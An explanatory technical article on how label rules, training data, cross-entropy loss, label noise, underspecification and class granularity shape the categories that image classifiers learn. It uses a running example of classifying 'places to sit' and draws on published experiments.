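# How Labels and Training Data Determine the Concepts an Image Classifier Learns, and How to Specify Functional Categories

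## The intended concept, the label rule and the category a classifier uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat or dog, healthy or fractured bone, or one of seventy families of aircraft. Its designers collect pictures, have people label them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers mostly agree with the labels. They do not write down what makes a picture belong to a class, so the category the program learns depends on the labels, the choice of pictures and how the program is built, and it may differ from the one they intended. Categories whose members share a use and little else, such as places to sit, are an especially difficult case.

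### Training, representations and test sets

Nearly all current image classifiers are artificial neural networks. A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers that record the strength of each colour at each point. These numbers pass through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum; the result is the unit's activation. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. During training, a loss function measures how far the scores for a labelled picture are from its label, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The designers' concept enters the network only through these labels. After many repetitions, the engineers freeze the weights. According to *Artificial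 Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), the finished network approximates the conditional probability of each label given the pixels.

A network's representation of a picture is the pattern of activations that the picture produces inside the network. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a network to distinguish seventy families of aircraft. Shortly before computing its final scores, this network represents a photograph as a seven-by-seven grid with 768 numbers at each position, about 37,000 in all. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes and then questions the usual account of a network's layers, in which early layers respond to colours and textures, middle layers to parts such as ears and fur, and late layers to whole animals. These stages arise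 in training without anyone programming them, and whether they deserve names like "fur" is disputed.

Engineers usually test a classifier by dividing their pictures at random, training on one portion and testing on the other. This detects a network that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not one that has learned a wrong rule that holds throughout the collection. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new images made in the same way, but when the shapes were moved to other corners its accuracy fell to chance, because it had sorted by location. Sorting by shape would have fitted the training images equally well, and so would counting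 white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More test images from the same source could not have shown which of these rules the network had learned. Because of the training objective itself, labelled examples always leave some choice of this kind open.

A cue is a property of an image that helps to predict its label. A shortcut is a cue that works in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. Grass is a cue for cows in most collections of photographs, and it is a shortcut because "cow" does not mean "animal on grass". Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows in pastures but miss them on beaches, and a pneumonia detector that worked largely by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, sometimes from a metal token visible on the scan. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, lists other cases, including classifiers that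 used a chest drain, the treatment for a collapsed lung, as a sign of the condition. Performance scores do not always reveal shortcuts, even when researchers look for them. The experiments in *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and compared the results. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but none for glaucoma, an eye disease.

### Three categories that can come apart

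*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from CSET at Georgetown University, uses the word "specification" for the task of conveying to a machine-learning system what its designers want. It compares failures at this task to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. One brief gives a fairly easy case, selecting the picture tiles that contain a traffic light, as in website security checks. Even this may be harder than it sounds, because somebody has to decide whether a tile showing only the pole counts, and the designers may not have considered that question.

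It helps to distinguish the intended concept, the label rule and the effective category. The intended concept is the category that the designers want the classifier to recognise. The label rule is the procedure, written or tacit, that actually determined which training images got which label. It includes the instructions to the annotators and whatever the annotators did when the instructions didn't cover a case. The effective category is the set of all images that the trained classifier assigns to a class, including images unlike any in the training set. For example, Geirhos and colleagues report that the images standard networks classify as "guitar" with high certainty include abstract patterns and what looks to people like white noise.

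Suppose a designer wants a classifier that finds places to sit. She asks annotators to mark pictures that show seating, but they work quickly and mark the ones with chairs. The pictures come from two convenient collections, one of furnished rooms and one of streets and fields. As a result, nearly every chair is indoors among tables, lamps and rugs, and nearly every room has a chair. A network can then score well by responding to any indoor furniture.

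| Picture | Place to sit (intended concept) | Marked by annotators (label rule) | Accepted by the network (effective category) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen chair at a table | yes | yes | yes |
| Low garden wall | yes | no | no |
| Folding chair on a beach | yes | yes | no |
| Dolls'-house chair in a toy living room | no | yes | yes |
| Bookcase in a living room | no | no | yes |

A discriminating example is an image on which two candidate rules give different labels, and every row but the first contains one. An ordinary test set is unlikely to reveal either failure. Beach chairs and chairless living rooms hardly occur in it, so the network's reliance on furniture goes undetected. Garden walls may occur often, but the same annotators labelled the test pictures, so rejecting a wall is scored as correct. Training on photographs of chairs on beaches and rooms without chairs would bring the effective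 category closer to the label rule, but no number of them would make it include garden walls. For that, the designer has to change the annotators' instructions.

Räz describes the same situation using terms that go back to the logician Gottlob Frege. A concept's extension is everything that falls under it, while its meaning includes the connections a person must know to be competent with it, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Annotators use the meaning of "chair" to label pictures, but the network receives only part of the extension, as some pictures with the label and some without, and none of the annotators' other knowledge about chairs. DeepMind researchers make a similar three-way distinction between wish, design (the objective that training optimises) and behaviour, according to MacSurfer's *Google’s DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*. In a classifier, nearly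 everything the objective contains about chairs comes from the labels, so the label rule is more useful to examine than the objective.

Most class lists name kinds of object, and places to sit fit badly into such a list. A boulder, a kerb and a sofa share no everyday name and do not look alike, but a person can sit on all of them. An affordance is an action that a thing or place makes possible for a particular body, so a dolls'-house chair affords sitting to a doll but not to a person. A functional category is one whose members share a use, whether or not they share a name or an appearance. *Is That a Chair?* (2019) applies this idea in robotics. A computer simulates a human body sitting down on an object, in each pose in which the object stands stably, and counts the object as a chair if one of these poses works. Appearance alone can mislead even about things sold as chairs. *A General Framework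 for the Representation of Function and Affordance* (2022) discusses the Balans chair, which has no back and a seat that is not level. Ho used this chair in a 1987 project to argue that function sometimes determines what category an object belongs to.

### What it takes to have a concept

Researchers studying animal minds asked whether sorting things shows a grasp of the concept before the question arose for image classifiers. In the 1970s, Richard Herrnstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at photographs containing a tree, and the birds then picked out trees in photographs they had never seen. Colin Allen and Marc Hauser objected that sorting is not enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* entry describes. A person can be taught to sort distributors from other car-engine parts by shape without knowing what a distributor is. Allen proposes that an animal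 may have a concept of X if it can tell some Xs from other things, detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and learn from this to do better. An ordinary image classifier can only sort, because its errors during training are identified using labels supplied from outside, and it stops learning once engineers freeze its weights.

A designer may not need a classifier to meet such strict demands, and most research on classifiers uses weaker requirements. The weakest is that the network classify its training images correctly. Meeting this requirement is not evidence that the network has learned any concept, since a lookup table could do the same, as Geirhos and colleagues remark, and networks can fit random noise perfectly, as Freiesleben notes.

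A more serious criterion is that the network sort unfamiliar pictures as people do. The pictures that count are discriminating examples, since the star-and-moon network passed on new images from the old source but failed as soon as location and shape were no longer correlated. A network will often meet this criterion only partly. Freiesleben mentions a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, and who has learned addition to a degree. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues that human minds in general possess concepts by degrees, and proposes measuring possession by how much information it takes to select a concept, relative to all the information the concept contains. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability where a shortcut would explain its success, adapting a maxim that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan laid down for animal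 behaviour in 1903. That is a sensible default, but it only places the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, and a good enough set of discriminating examples can meet that burden.

The strictest criterion requires some feature inside the network to both track the concept and cause the sorting. Freiesleben states this as two conditions on a part of a model. The first, coactivation, is that the part becomes active when the network receives instances of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's contribution to the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, includes both conditions in its definition of a feature, whose activation must predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. The survey adds that a network's concepts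 need not be ones people have a word for.

### Freiesleben's case against concepts in single units

Freiesleben proposed his two conditions to examine an argument he found widespread among machine-learning researchers. According to this argument, networks now perform tasks that only people could perform before, and people use concepts to perform them, so the networks must have developed the same concepts, located in identifiable parts of the network. Freiesleben accepts, based on their record, that networks predict well, but notes that theory does not yet explain why.

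Räz finds evidence both for and against the view that neural networks learn human concepts. Engineers routinely reuse layers trained for one task in another with little new data, which would fail if the layers had captured only accidental features of the first dataset. Testing with concept activation vectors gives more specific support. A researcher gathers pictures that illustrate a concept, finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other pictures, and checks whether a shift along that direction alters the predictions. By this measure, the colour red contributes to the class "fire engine". The method's weakness is that it depends on which pictures the researcher chooses. If basketballs are the only orange things in them, a direction meant to represent basketballs may represent orange instead. Räz has a related worry that where people see an aeroplane, a network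 may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

Adversarial examples, however, show that networks do not rely only on human concepts, because noise too faint for people to notice can change a network's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon". Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts along with other patterns, such as fine textures, that reliably predict a class but that people do not use.

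Freiesleben's sharpest criticism is of the claim that single units represent concepts. Some of the evidence for that claim comes from network dissection, which compares the image regions where a unit is most active with the regions that people have outlined as, say, a wheel. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Freiesleben points out that the threshold for counting a unit as a detector was 0.04, that even the best examples shown scored only about 0.3, and that in one network up to 37 different units matched "airplane". He also objects that overlap shows at most that a unit is active where the concept appears. When researchers removed units, recognition of the affected class fell by around 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

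Other removal experiments suggest that this estimate is too low. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) removed 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a scene classifier. This cut the classifier's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 53.5 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. The other classes depended on small groups of units to a similar extent. This is good evidence that the units have a functional role, and it weakens the impression that removing units never does much. It does not refute Freiesleben's narrower thesis, because the experiment picked the units for their importance to a class and removed them as a group, so it could still be true that no single unit stands for the ski resort.

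Sharma's aircraft classifier shows that one of the two conditions can be met without the other. Sharma used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, and chose eight features that seemed to correspond to things like landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts. Blurring the area around the point where one of these features was most active changed the predicted aircraft in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for a randomly chosen area. Suppressing the feature everywhere in the image never changed a prediction. Sharma acknowledges that suppressing features one at a time may understate their role if several carry the same evidence. Coactivation also needs careful interpretation, because the place where a feature is active doesn't always show what activates it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder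 Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature that seemed to mark an open mouth but also required eyes and a nose.

A network can also use a category that no single unit represents. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Neural Categories* describes an imaginary factory with two sorts of objects, one of which is typically blue, egg-shaped, furred, luminous and rich in vanadium, and a network that only links pairs of these properties. Given a furred, egg-shaped object, the network predicts that it glows and contains vanadium. The network therefore treats such objects as a kind, even though a search for a unit representing that kind would find none.

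For these reasons, comparison with people on unfamiliar pictures is the most directly testable criterion. It requires only well-chosen images and human answers to compare with the network's, and it bears on the effective category itself. Researchers can also test the causal criterion by intervening on activations, but failing to find a single decisive unit proves little, because the evidence may be spread over many units. Finding one would not show that the network sorts pictures as the designer intended. A network could have a single clean feature for chairs, lose all ability to sort when that feature was removed, and still reject the garden wall.

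## What the training objective fixes and what it leaves open

Engineers train most image classifiers by minimising a loss function called cross-entropy. A short calculation shows which outputs minimise this loss, and therefore how much of a category the labelled pictures determine.

### The output with the lowest loss

The final scores of a classifier pass through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. These serve as probabilities. Write q(y|x) for the probability that the network assigns to label y when it receives image x. If y is the label that the image carries in the training set, the loss for that image is

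−ln q(y|x).

A network that gives the label a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 4.61 at 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

Suppose that many training images look the same to the network, and that a fraction p of them carry the label "sittable". If the network's output for "sittable" is q, its average loss on these images is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

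The slope of this curve, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only where q = p, and the curve rises on either side, so the average loss is lowest when the network's output equals the share of such images that carry the label. If p is 0.7, for example, the average loss is 0.61 for an output of 0.7, 0.69 for 0.5, and 1.39 for 0.99.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, set out the general case. Let P(y|x) be the probability that image x carries label y in the training distribution, the source from which the training images and their labels come. The loss, averaged over that distribution, is the sum of two terms:

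average loss = H(Y|X) + average over x of D(x), where D(x) = Σ P(y|x) ln( P(y|x) / q(y|x) ), summed over the labels y.

H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, measures how unpredictable the labels remain once the image is known, and training cannot change it. D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(y|x) and q(y|x), which is never negative and is zero only if they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when q(y|x) = P(y|x) for every image that occurs in the training distribution. This result applies to the whole distribution, but a real training set is a finite sample, and a large network can also lower its loss on that sample by memorising the label of each image, including any labels that are wrong.

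P(y|x) describes the labels, so the network is trained to match the labeling rule rather than the intended concept. The loss is an average in which each image counts in proportion to how often it occurs in training. An image that never occurs has zero weight, so the network's answer to it does not affect the loss. The network's design and training history determine that answer.

### Two rules that nearly agree

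In a hypothetical example, a designer has 10,000 photographs, each correctly labeled for whether a person could sit on the main object. Nearly all show either an ordinary chair or something that is neither a chair nor a seat.

| | A person can sit on it | A person cannot sit on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 4,950 | 40 (such as dolls'-house chairs) |
| Not a chair | 60 (such as walls and steps) | 4,950 |

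A network that labels chairs "sittable" and everything else "not sittable" is right about 9,900 photographs, or 99%. The loss distinguishes this rule from the correct one only slightly. If the network relies only on whether the object is a chair, its best outputs are 0.992 for chairs and 0.012 for everything else, which give an average loss of 0.056. The average loss is 0.693 if the network outputs 0.5 for every photograph, and zero if it applies a perfect rule for sitting. Recognising chairs therefore achieves 92% of the possible reduction in loss, and the remaining 8% depends on the 100 photographs that the chair rule gets wrong. Adding photographs in the same proportions would not change these percentages.

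If the designer had no photographs in the two small cells, both rules would be 100% accurate with a loss of zero, and the labels would not favor either one. Which rule the network learned would then depend on which cues it tends to pick up. The rules would give different results in a park where 30% of the pictures show walls, steps, broken chairs and the like. The chair rule would be right only 70% of the time there, and because its errors are confident, its average loss would rise to about 1.4, twice the loss from guessing.

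*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets rather than photographs. By design, every training string either had properly nested brackets and equal numbers of opening and closing ones, or had neither property. The networks varied in depth, regularisation and random starting point, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. They were then tested on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as a counting rule would, and another rejected most of them, as a nesting rule would.

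A third, smaller cluster of networks judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket. That rule fails on half of the negative training strings, so these networks could not have used it in training and still reached 99% accuracy. The researchers suspect it was left over from an early stage of learning, and it appeared only in single-layer networks trained without regularisation. These are toy networks, but the result matters for image classifiers too, because it shows that a network's answers outside the training distribution need not follow any rule that fits the training data.

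### Random and systematic label errors

The labels in the table were all correct, but real annotators make mistakes, and the formula for the lowest loss shows which mistakes change what a network learns. Suppose that 30% of labels flip at random, whatever the picture shows. Sittable things are then labelled "sittable" 70% of the time, so the best output for them drops from 1 to 0.7, and for everything else it rises from 0 to 0.3. The network is less confident, but the higher-scoring class stays the same. Now suppose that annotators label everything correctly except steps, which they label "not sittable" 80% of the time. The best output for a step is then 0.2, so the network will classify every step as not sittable. If steps make up 1% of the photographs, only 0.8% of all labels are wrong, yet they change the category more than the 30% that flipped at random.

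Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, give the general formula. The probability that image x carries label k is

m(k|x) = Σ η(i→k, x) · m\*(i|x), summed over the classes i,

where m\*(i|x) is the probability that i is the correct class and η(i→k, x) is the probability that annotators turn i into k on that image. If errors spread evenly over c classes, the correct label stays the most common until the error rate reaches (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. If all errors for a class go to one particular other class, the limit is 50% however many classes there are. When η depends on the image, no overall error rate is safe, because the errors may all fall on one kind of picture.

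Labels can remain informative even when most of them are wrong. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires only that, for each image, the rates of false rejection and false acceptance add up to less than one. Steps would satisfy this if annotators wrongly accepted things that look like steps only 5% of the time. Somebody who knew both rates could work out the correct answer from the labels. Ordinary training has no access to these rates, so the classifier learns the majority label.

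An error is systematic if it recurs. *Imperfect Segmentation Labels* (2018), a paper on medical scans, calls an error biased if the annotator would repeat it when labeling the same item again. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides error more finely, drawing on survey research and psychology to model a label's error as the sum of the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and passing influences such as tiredness. Passing influences should largely average out over many pictures. Personal tendencies may also average out if many people with different habits share the work, but not if they all read the instructions in the same way. Errors caused by the item itself do not average out, because anyone labeling a similar picture is likely to make the same mistake.

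Experiments support the optimistic half of this argument. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A tenth of the random labels were right by chance, so at the highest noise level each image carried its correct label about 11 times in 101 and each wrong label about 10 times. A network trained on these labels still recognised 91% of clean test digits. The result held when the errors favoured particular digits, until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. Noisier labels required more data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*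 (2022) later proved robustness to evenly spread errors, assuming that the network approaches the true probabilities as its data grow.

The 50% limit also appears in experiments. Oyen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to test several training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. When all the wrong labels for a class named the same other class, the method CleanLab reached 83% accuracy with 40% of labels wrong, but only 22% with 60% wrong. When the errors were spread over five classes, it reached 82% with 60% wrong.

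Some of the clearest comparisons between random and systematic label errors come from segmentation, in which a network classifies each pixel of a medical scan. *Label noise in segmentation networks* (Vorontsov and Kadoury, 2021) distorted the outlines of brain tumours in the training labels. Warping each outline at random lowered the networks' scores by at most 6%, even when the distortions were unrealistically large. Shifting every outline five pixels in the same direction lowered scores by about 10%, and a thirty-pixel shift lowered them by about 53% for three of the four networks. Consistency alone did not make an error disastrous, since removing the left half of every tumour from the labels lowered scores by only 5 to 8%. These networks used a loss based on overlap instead of cross-entropy, so the contrast between random and systematic errors does not depend on the exact loss formula.

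In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with cross-entropy on 500 heart ultrasound images. They introduced errors into a randomly chosen portion of the training images. Random errors could affect any structure of the heart, while systematic errors always took the same form, such as labelling the heart's muscle wall as part of the chamber it encloses. Random errors had surprisingly little effect and systematic ones did more harm, but the network still performed well with up to half of the images affected. This is roughly consistent with the majority argument, because the correct label remained more common for each structure. Annotators who reject steps are a harder case, because their errors outnumber the correct labels for pictures of steps.

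Label errors that depend on the picture are the most realistic kind, and their effects are the least settled. In simulations with two-dimensional data, Oyen and colleagues found that accuracy fell markedly with only 10 to 20% of labels wrong if the errors targeted clear examples and gave them their most plausible wrong label. On CIFAR-10, where they tied errors to visual similarity, getting 20% of labels wrong in this way did hardly more harm than errors that ignored the picture. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, created such errors by degrading pictures and having four classifiers label the results. The mistakes were systematic, with severe pixel noise turning many classes into "frog" and blur turning many into "cat". At error rates of around 10 and 20%, networks trained on these labels did about as well as networks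 trained on an older benchmark whose errors came from unreliable annotators. At higher rates, two popular methods for handling bad labels failed in ways that the older benchmark had not revealed. The worst cases in the theory are therefore possible, but moderate rates of picture-dependent error need not do severe damage.

Random errors also do some harm, because networks memorise them. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different sizes on digits and photographs with a fixed share of random labels. In the largest networks, the representations before the last layer were almost as informative as those learned from clean labels, and the noise mostly damaged the final scores. The networks still made more errors on clean test pictures, because they had fitted individual wrong labels that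 an ideal minimiser would have averaged out.

Random errors in the test labels lower the measured accuracy, which gives some warning, but systematic errors may not. In an experiment in *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), a quarter of the training labels were wrong, yet accuracy seemed to stay high on the validation set, the labelled examples that engineers hold back to monitor training. When both sets contained the same systematic errors, the validation score did not show the loss of real accuracy.

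### Underspecification

Ties between rules also occur in standard training, without anyone arranging them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They illustrate this with an epidemic model. At first, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case numbers determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and D fit them equally well, but their forecasts can differ by orders of magnitude at the peak.

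To look for the same thing in image classifiers, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the initial weights. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. It averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

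The researchers also used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two copies gave different answers for 51% of these pictures on average, compared with 16% for ImageNet. Part of the increase reflects low accuracy, because networks that are wrong about three-quarters of the pictures have many ways to disagree. But the copies' accuracy on ObjectNet also varied by more than chance errors would explain. Copies of a larger network trained on far more data disagreed less, though their rate of disagreement still rose from 6% on ImageNet to 25% on ObjectNet.

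Medical classifiers behaved similarly. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. The evidence was weaker for ten classifiers of skin conditions. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but only one type showed variation that seemed larger than sampling error would produce.

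D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves the score. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions that worry them. Since the doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, the best possible score on that collection requires using the ink, and retraining with another seed would be likely to produce the same defect. In an underspecified problem, a network with the intended rule would score as well as any other, but training may not produce it. Such problems lack what statisticians call positivity, meaning that every relevant combination of properties has some chance of occurring. The rules for chairs and sitting are tied in this way because two of the four combinations are missing.

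Training several copies of the classifier and comparing their answers on unusual pictures is a useful way to check whether the data left something open. Disagreement shows that it did, but agreement is weaker evidence that it did not, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

The effect of the seed depends greatly on what one measures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often one can prove that no small change to an input will alter a network's answer. Across only ten seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for ImageNet accuracy in an earlier study of 50 seeds. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, study comparisons of medical classifiers, for which published studies report variation between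 seeds of 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. In their simulations, a variation of one point made an advantage of about one point unreliable, however large the test set. They caution that their estimates come from datasets of a few hundred scans and may be too high for larger ones.

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) try to remove the disagreement within a group of models with similar accuracy, which they call a Rashomon set. They correct individual predictions where the models conflict. One method uses a validation set to find regions where some models are biased, then adjusts those models. This made the models more consistent while keeping their accuracy competitive. For the chair and sitting rules, such a repair would work only if the validation set included some correctly labeled garden walls.

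## How the list of classes shapes what a network represents

The designers of a classifier choose its classes before annotators label any pictures. They could sort a million photographs into two classes, such as natural and manufactured things, or into a thousand, including Persian cats and fire engines. Label granularity, meaning how finely the classes divide the images, affects what a network represents as well as the answers it can give. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so the loss for a picture of a poodle is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "terrier" or "fire engine". A long list of classes therefore rewards a network for detecting small differences between breeds, but not for representing all dogs as alike. With a short list, the network has to separate broad groups and can ignore the breeds.

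### Common features and subclass features

Engineers often train a network in two stages. They first pretrain it to classify a large collection of images, then fine-tune it by training it further on the task they care about. Pretraining with many narrow classes often gives better results, even when the final task has only a few broad ones. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* with a mathematical model of how a network learns features, the image properties its units respond to.

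Suppose a network is trained to tell cats from dogs. Ear shape separates most cats from most dogs and is visible in most photographs. Each breed also has its own features, such as a type of fur, but these appear only in pictures of that breed. A network that has learned ear shape already has a low loss, so training does little to teach it the fur types, and it may then fail on a close-up that doesn't show the ears. If the labels are breeds instead, each breed's fur is as common within its class as its ear shape, and the network learns both.

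The theorem concerns simplified images made of patches, each of which is a list of d numbers. There are two broad classes with k subclasses each. Each broad class has a common feature v, and each subclass has its own further feature w. All the features are equally strong and at right angles to one another. A patch contains the common feature (αv + ζ), the subclass feature (αw + ζ) or only random noise (ζ), where α is close to 1. "Easy" images contain about as many common-feature patches as subclass-feature patches. "Hard" images contain the subclass feature but not the common feature. They also contain faint traces of the other class's common feature and one patch of strong noise as distractions. The network has two layers and trains only on easy images.

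Before training, the network's random weights respond about equally to every feature. With coarse labels, the feature common to a class occurs in every training image of that class, while each subclass feature occurs in only about one image in k. The response to the common feature therefore grows about k times as fast. Once it is strong enough to classify the training images, the loss is close to zero and learning nearly stops. By then the response to the common feature is of the order of ln d, while the response to each subclass feature is at most of the order of (ln d)/k. With 100 breeds of dog, the network would respond to a breed's own feature roughly a hundredth as strongly as to the common feature.

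Fine labels change this because they give the network a separate output for each subclass. Within one subclass both features are equally frequent, so the network's responses to them grow at similar rates. To get a broad label from this network, the researchers take the broad class that contains the highest-scoring subclass. They prove that, as d grows, the coarsely trained network's error rate tends to zero on easy images but stays above a fixed level on hard ones, even with very long training. The finely trained network's error rate tends to zero on both, provided that k is at most d to the power 0.4.

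The model makes the strong assumptions that the labels contain no mistakes, no two features resemble each other and the training set contains no hard images. Hong and colleagues accept that their setting exaggerates the effect. The model also assumes that every broad class has a common visible feature, which a functional category may lack. If most photographs of seating showed a backrest, the backrest would be the common feature and a garden wall, which has none, would be a hard image. If seating had no common visible feature, the network would have to learn walls, steps and stools separately, even with a coarse label.

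Experiments with real photographs support this idea. Hong and colleagues pretrained a network on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, after merging its classes to various degrees using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from specific to general. The more classes the pretraining used, the more accurate the network was after fine-tuning on the 1,000-class task. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), reports that a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k with only about 1,000 classes was hardly more accurate than one pretrained without ImageNet-21k, although the first network had trained on about ten times as many images.

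Finer classes are not always better. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, the final task was to sort pictures into 11 broad groups. Pretraining on narrower biological groups reduced errors until there were about 1,000 groups, after which errors rose again. Giving each picture its own label worked very badly, as did assigning classes at random. When an algorithm grouped the pictures by similarity, its groups were much more useful if it worked within each of the 11 broad groups than if it could mix them. The biologists' taxonomy was better than either. Extra classes thus help if they divide the images by properties that also matter for the final task.

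### Eight classes against a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained hundreds of networks on the same ImageNet photographs, with the same network design and training procedure, but changed the number of classes.

The researchers derived their classes from the representations of an existing network, such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text. They recorded the pattern of activations that each of about 1.26 million images produced in the network, then found the principal components of these patterns. The first component is the direction along which the patterns vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Splitting the images at the median of the first component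 gives two classes of equal size. Splitting them at the median of the second as well gives four, and n splits give 2ⁿ. In CLIP, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second runs from big cats to fruit on branches. The researchers made sets of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 classes. In the set of eight, each class held between about 94,000 and 221,000 very varied pictures.

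New networks then learned these classes from random starting weights. Most had a fairly simple design modelled on AlexNet, a network from 2012. The comparison network had the same design but learned ImageNet's 1,000 ordinary classes. Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with brains using representational similarity analysis. For every pair of test images, they calculated how much the network's activation patterns for the two images differed (one minus their correlation), and did the same for the brain's responses. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of differences. It is 1 if both lists rank the pairs in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

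The brain data came from fMRI recordings of eight people viewing the same 907 photographs and electrode recordings from two macaques viewing 5,000 images. For human judgements of similarity, Mehta and Bonner used the THINGS collection, in which 12,340 people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. A model fitted to the 4.7 million answers gives the similarity of any two of 1,854 objects.

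Networks trained on as few as eight classes agreed with high-level visual areas in both people and macaques at least as well as the 1,000-class network did. The advantage was clearer for human judgements. When the classes came from CLIP, every coarsely trained network, even those trained on only two classes, agreed with people better than every 1,000-class network did. An eight-class network was closer to human judgement on 82% of the objects. It also scored higher than ten widely used networks, though the researchers did not test those differences for statistical significance. Coarse networks trained on only 10,000 images still outscored the 1,000-class network trained on about a million. The pattern recurred in three more modern designs, with one network trained for each condition.

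Several checks narrow the possible explanations for this. When Mehta and Bonner reduced the representations of both kinds of network to their leading principal components, the coarse network matched the brain better from three components onwards, so it had not simply learned a compressed version of the 1,000-class representation. In early visual areas, which respond to simple properties such as edges, training made little difference, and an untrained network was the best match for the first visual area in macaques. On another measure, which reweights a network's features to predict each point in the brain, the coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class network with eight classes but did not match it until 32.

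The most informative check used classes made from raw pixels. The researchers shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and applied the same procedure to the 12,288 colour values, so the classes reflected properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes matched high-level visual cortex less closely than an untrained network did. A short list of classes is therefore no advantage in itself. As with the groupings of iNaturalist pictures, the result depends on which properties define the classes.

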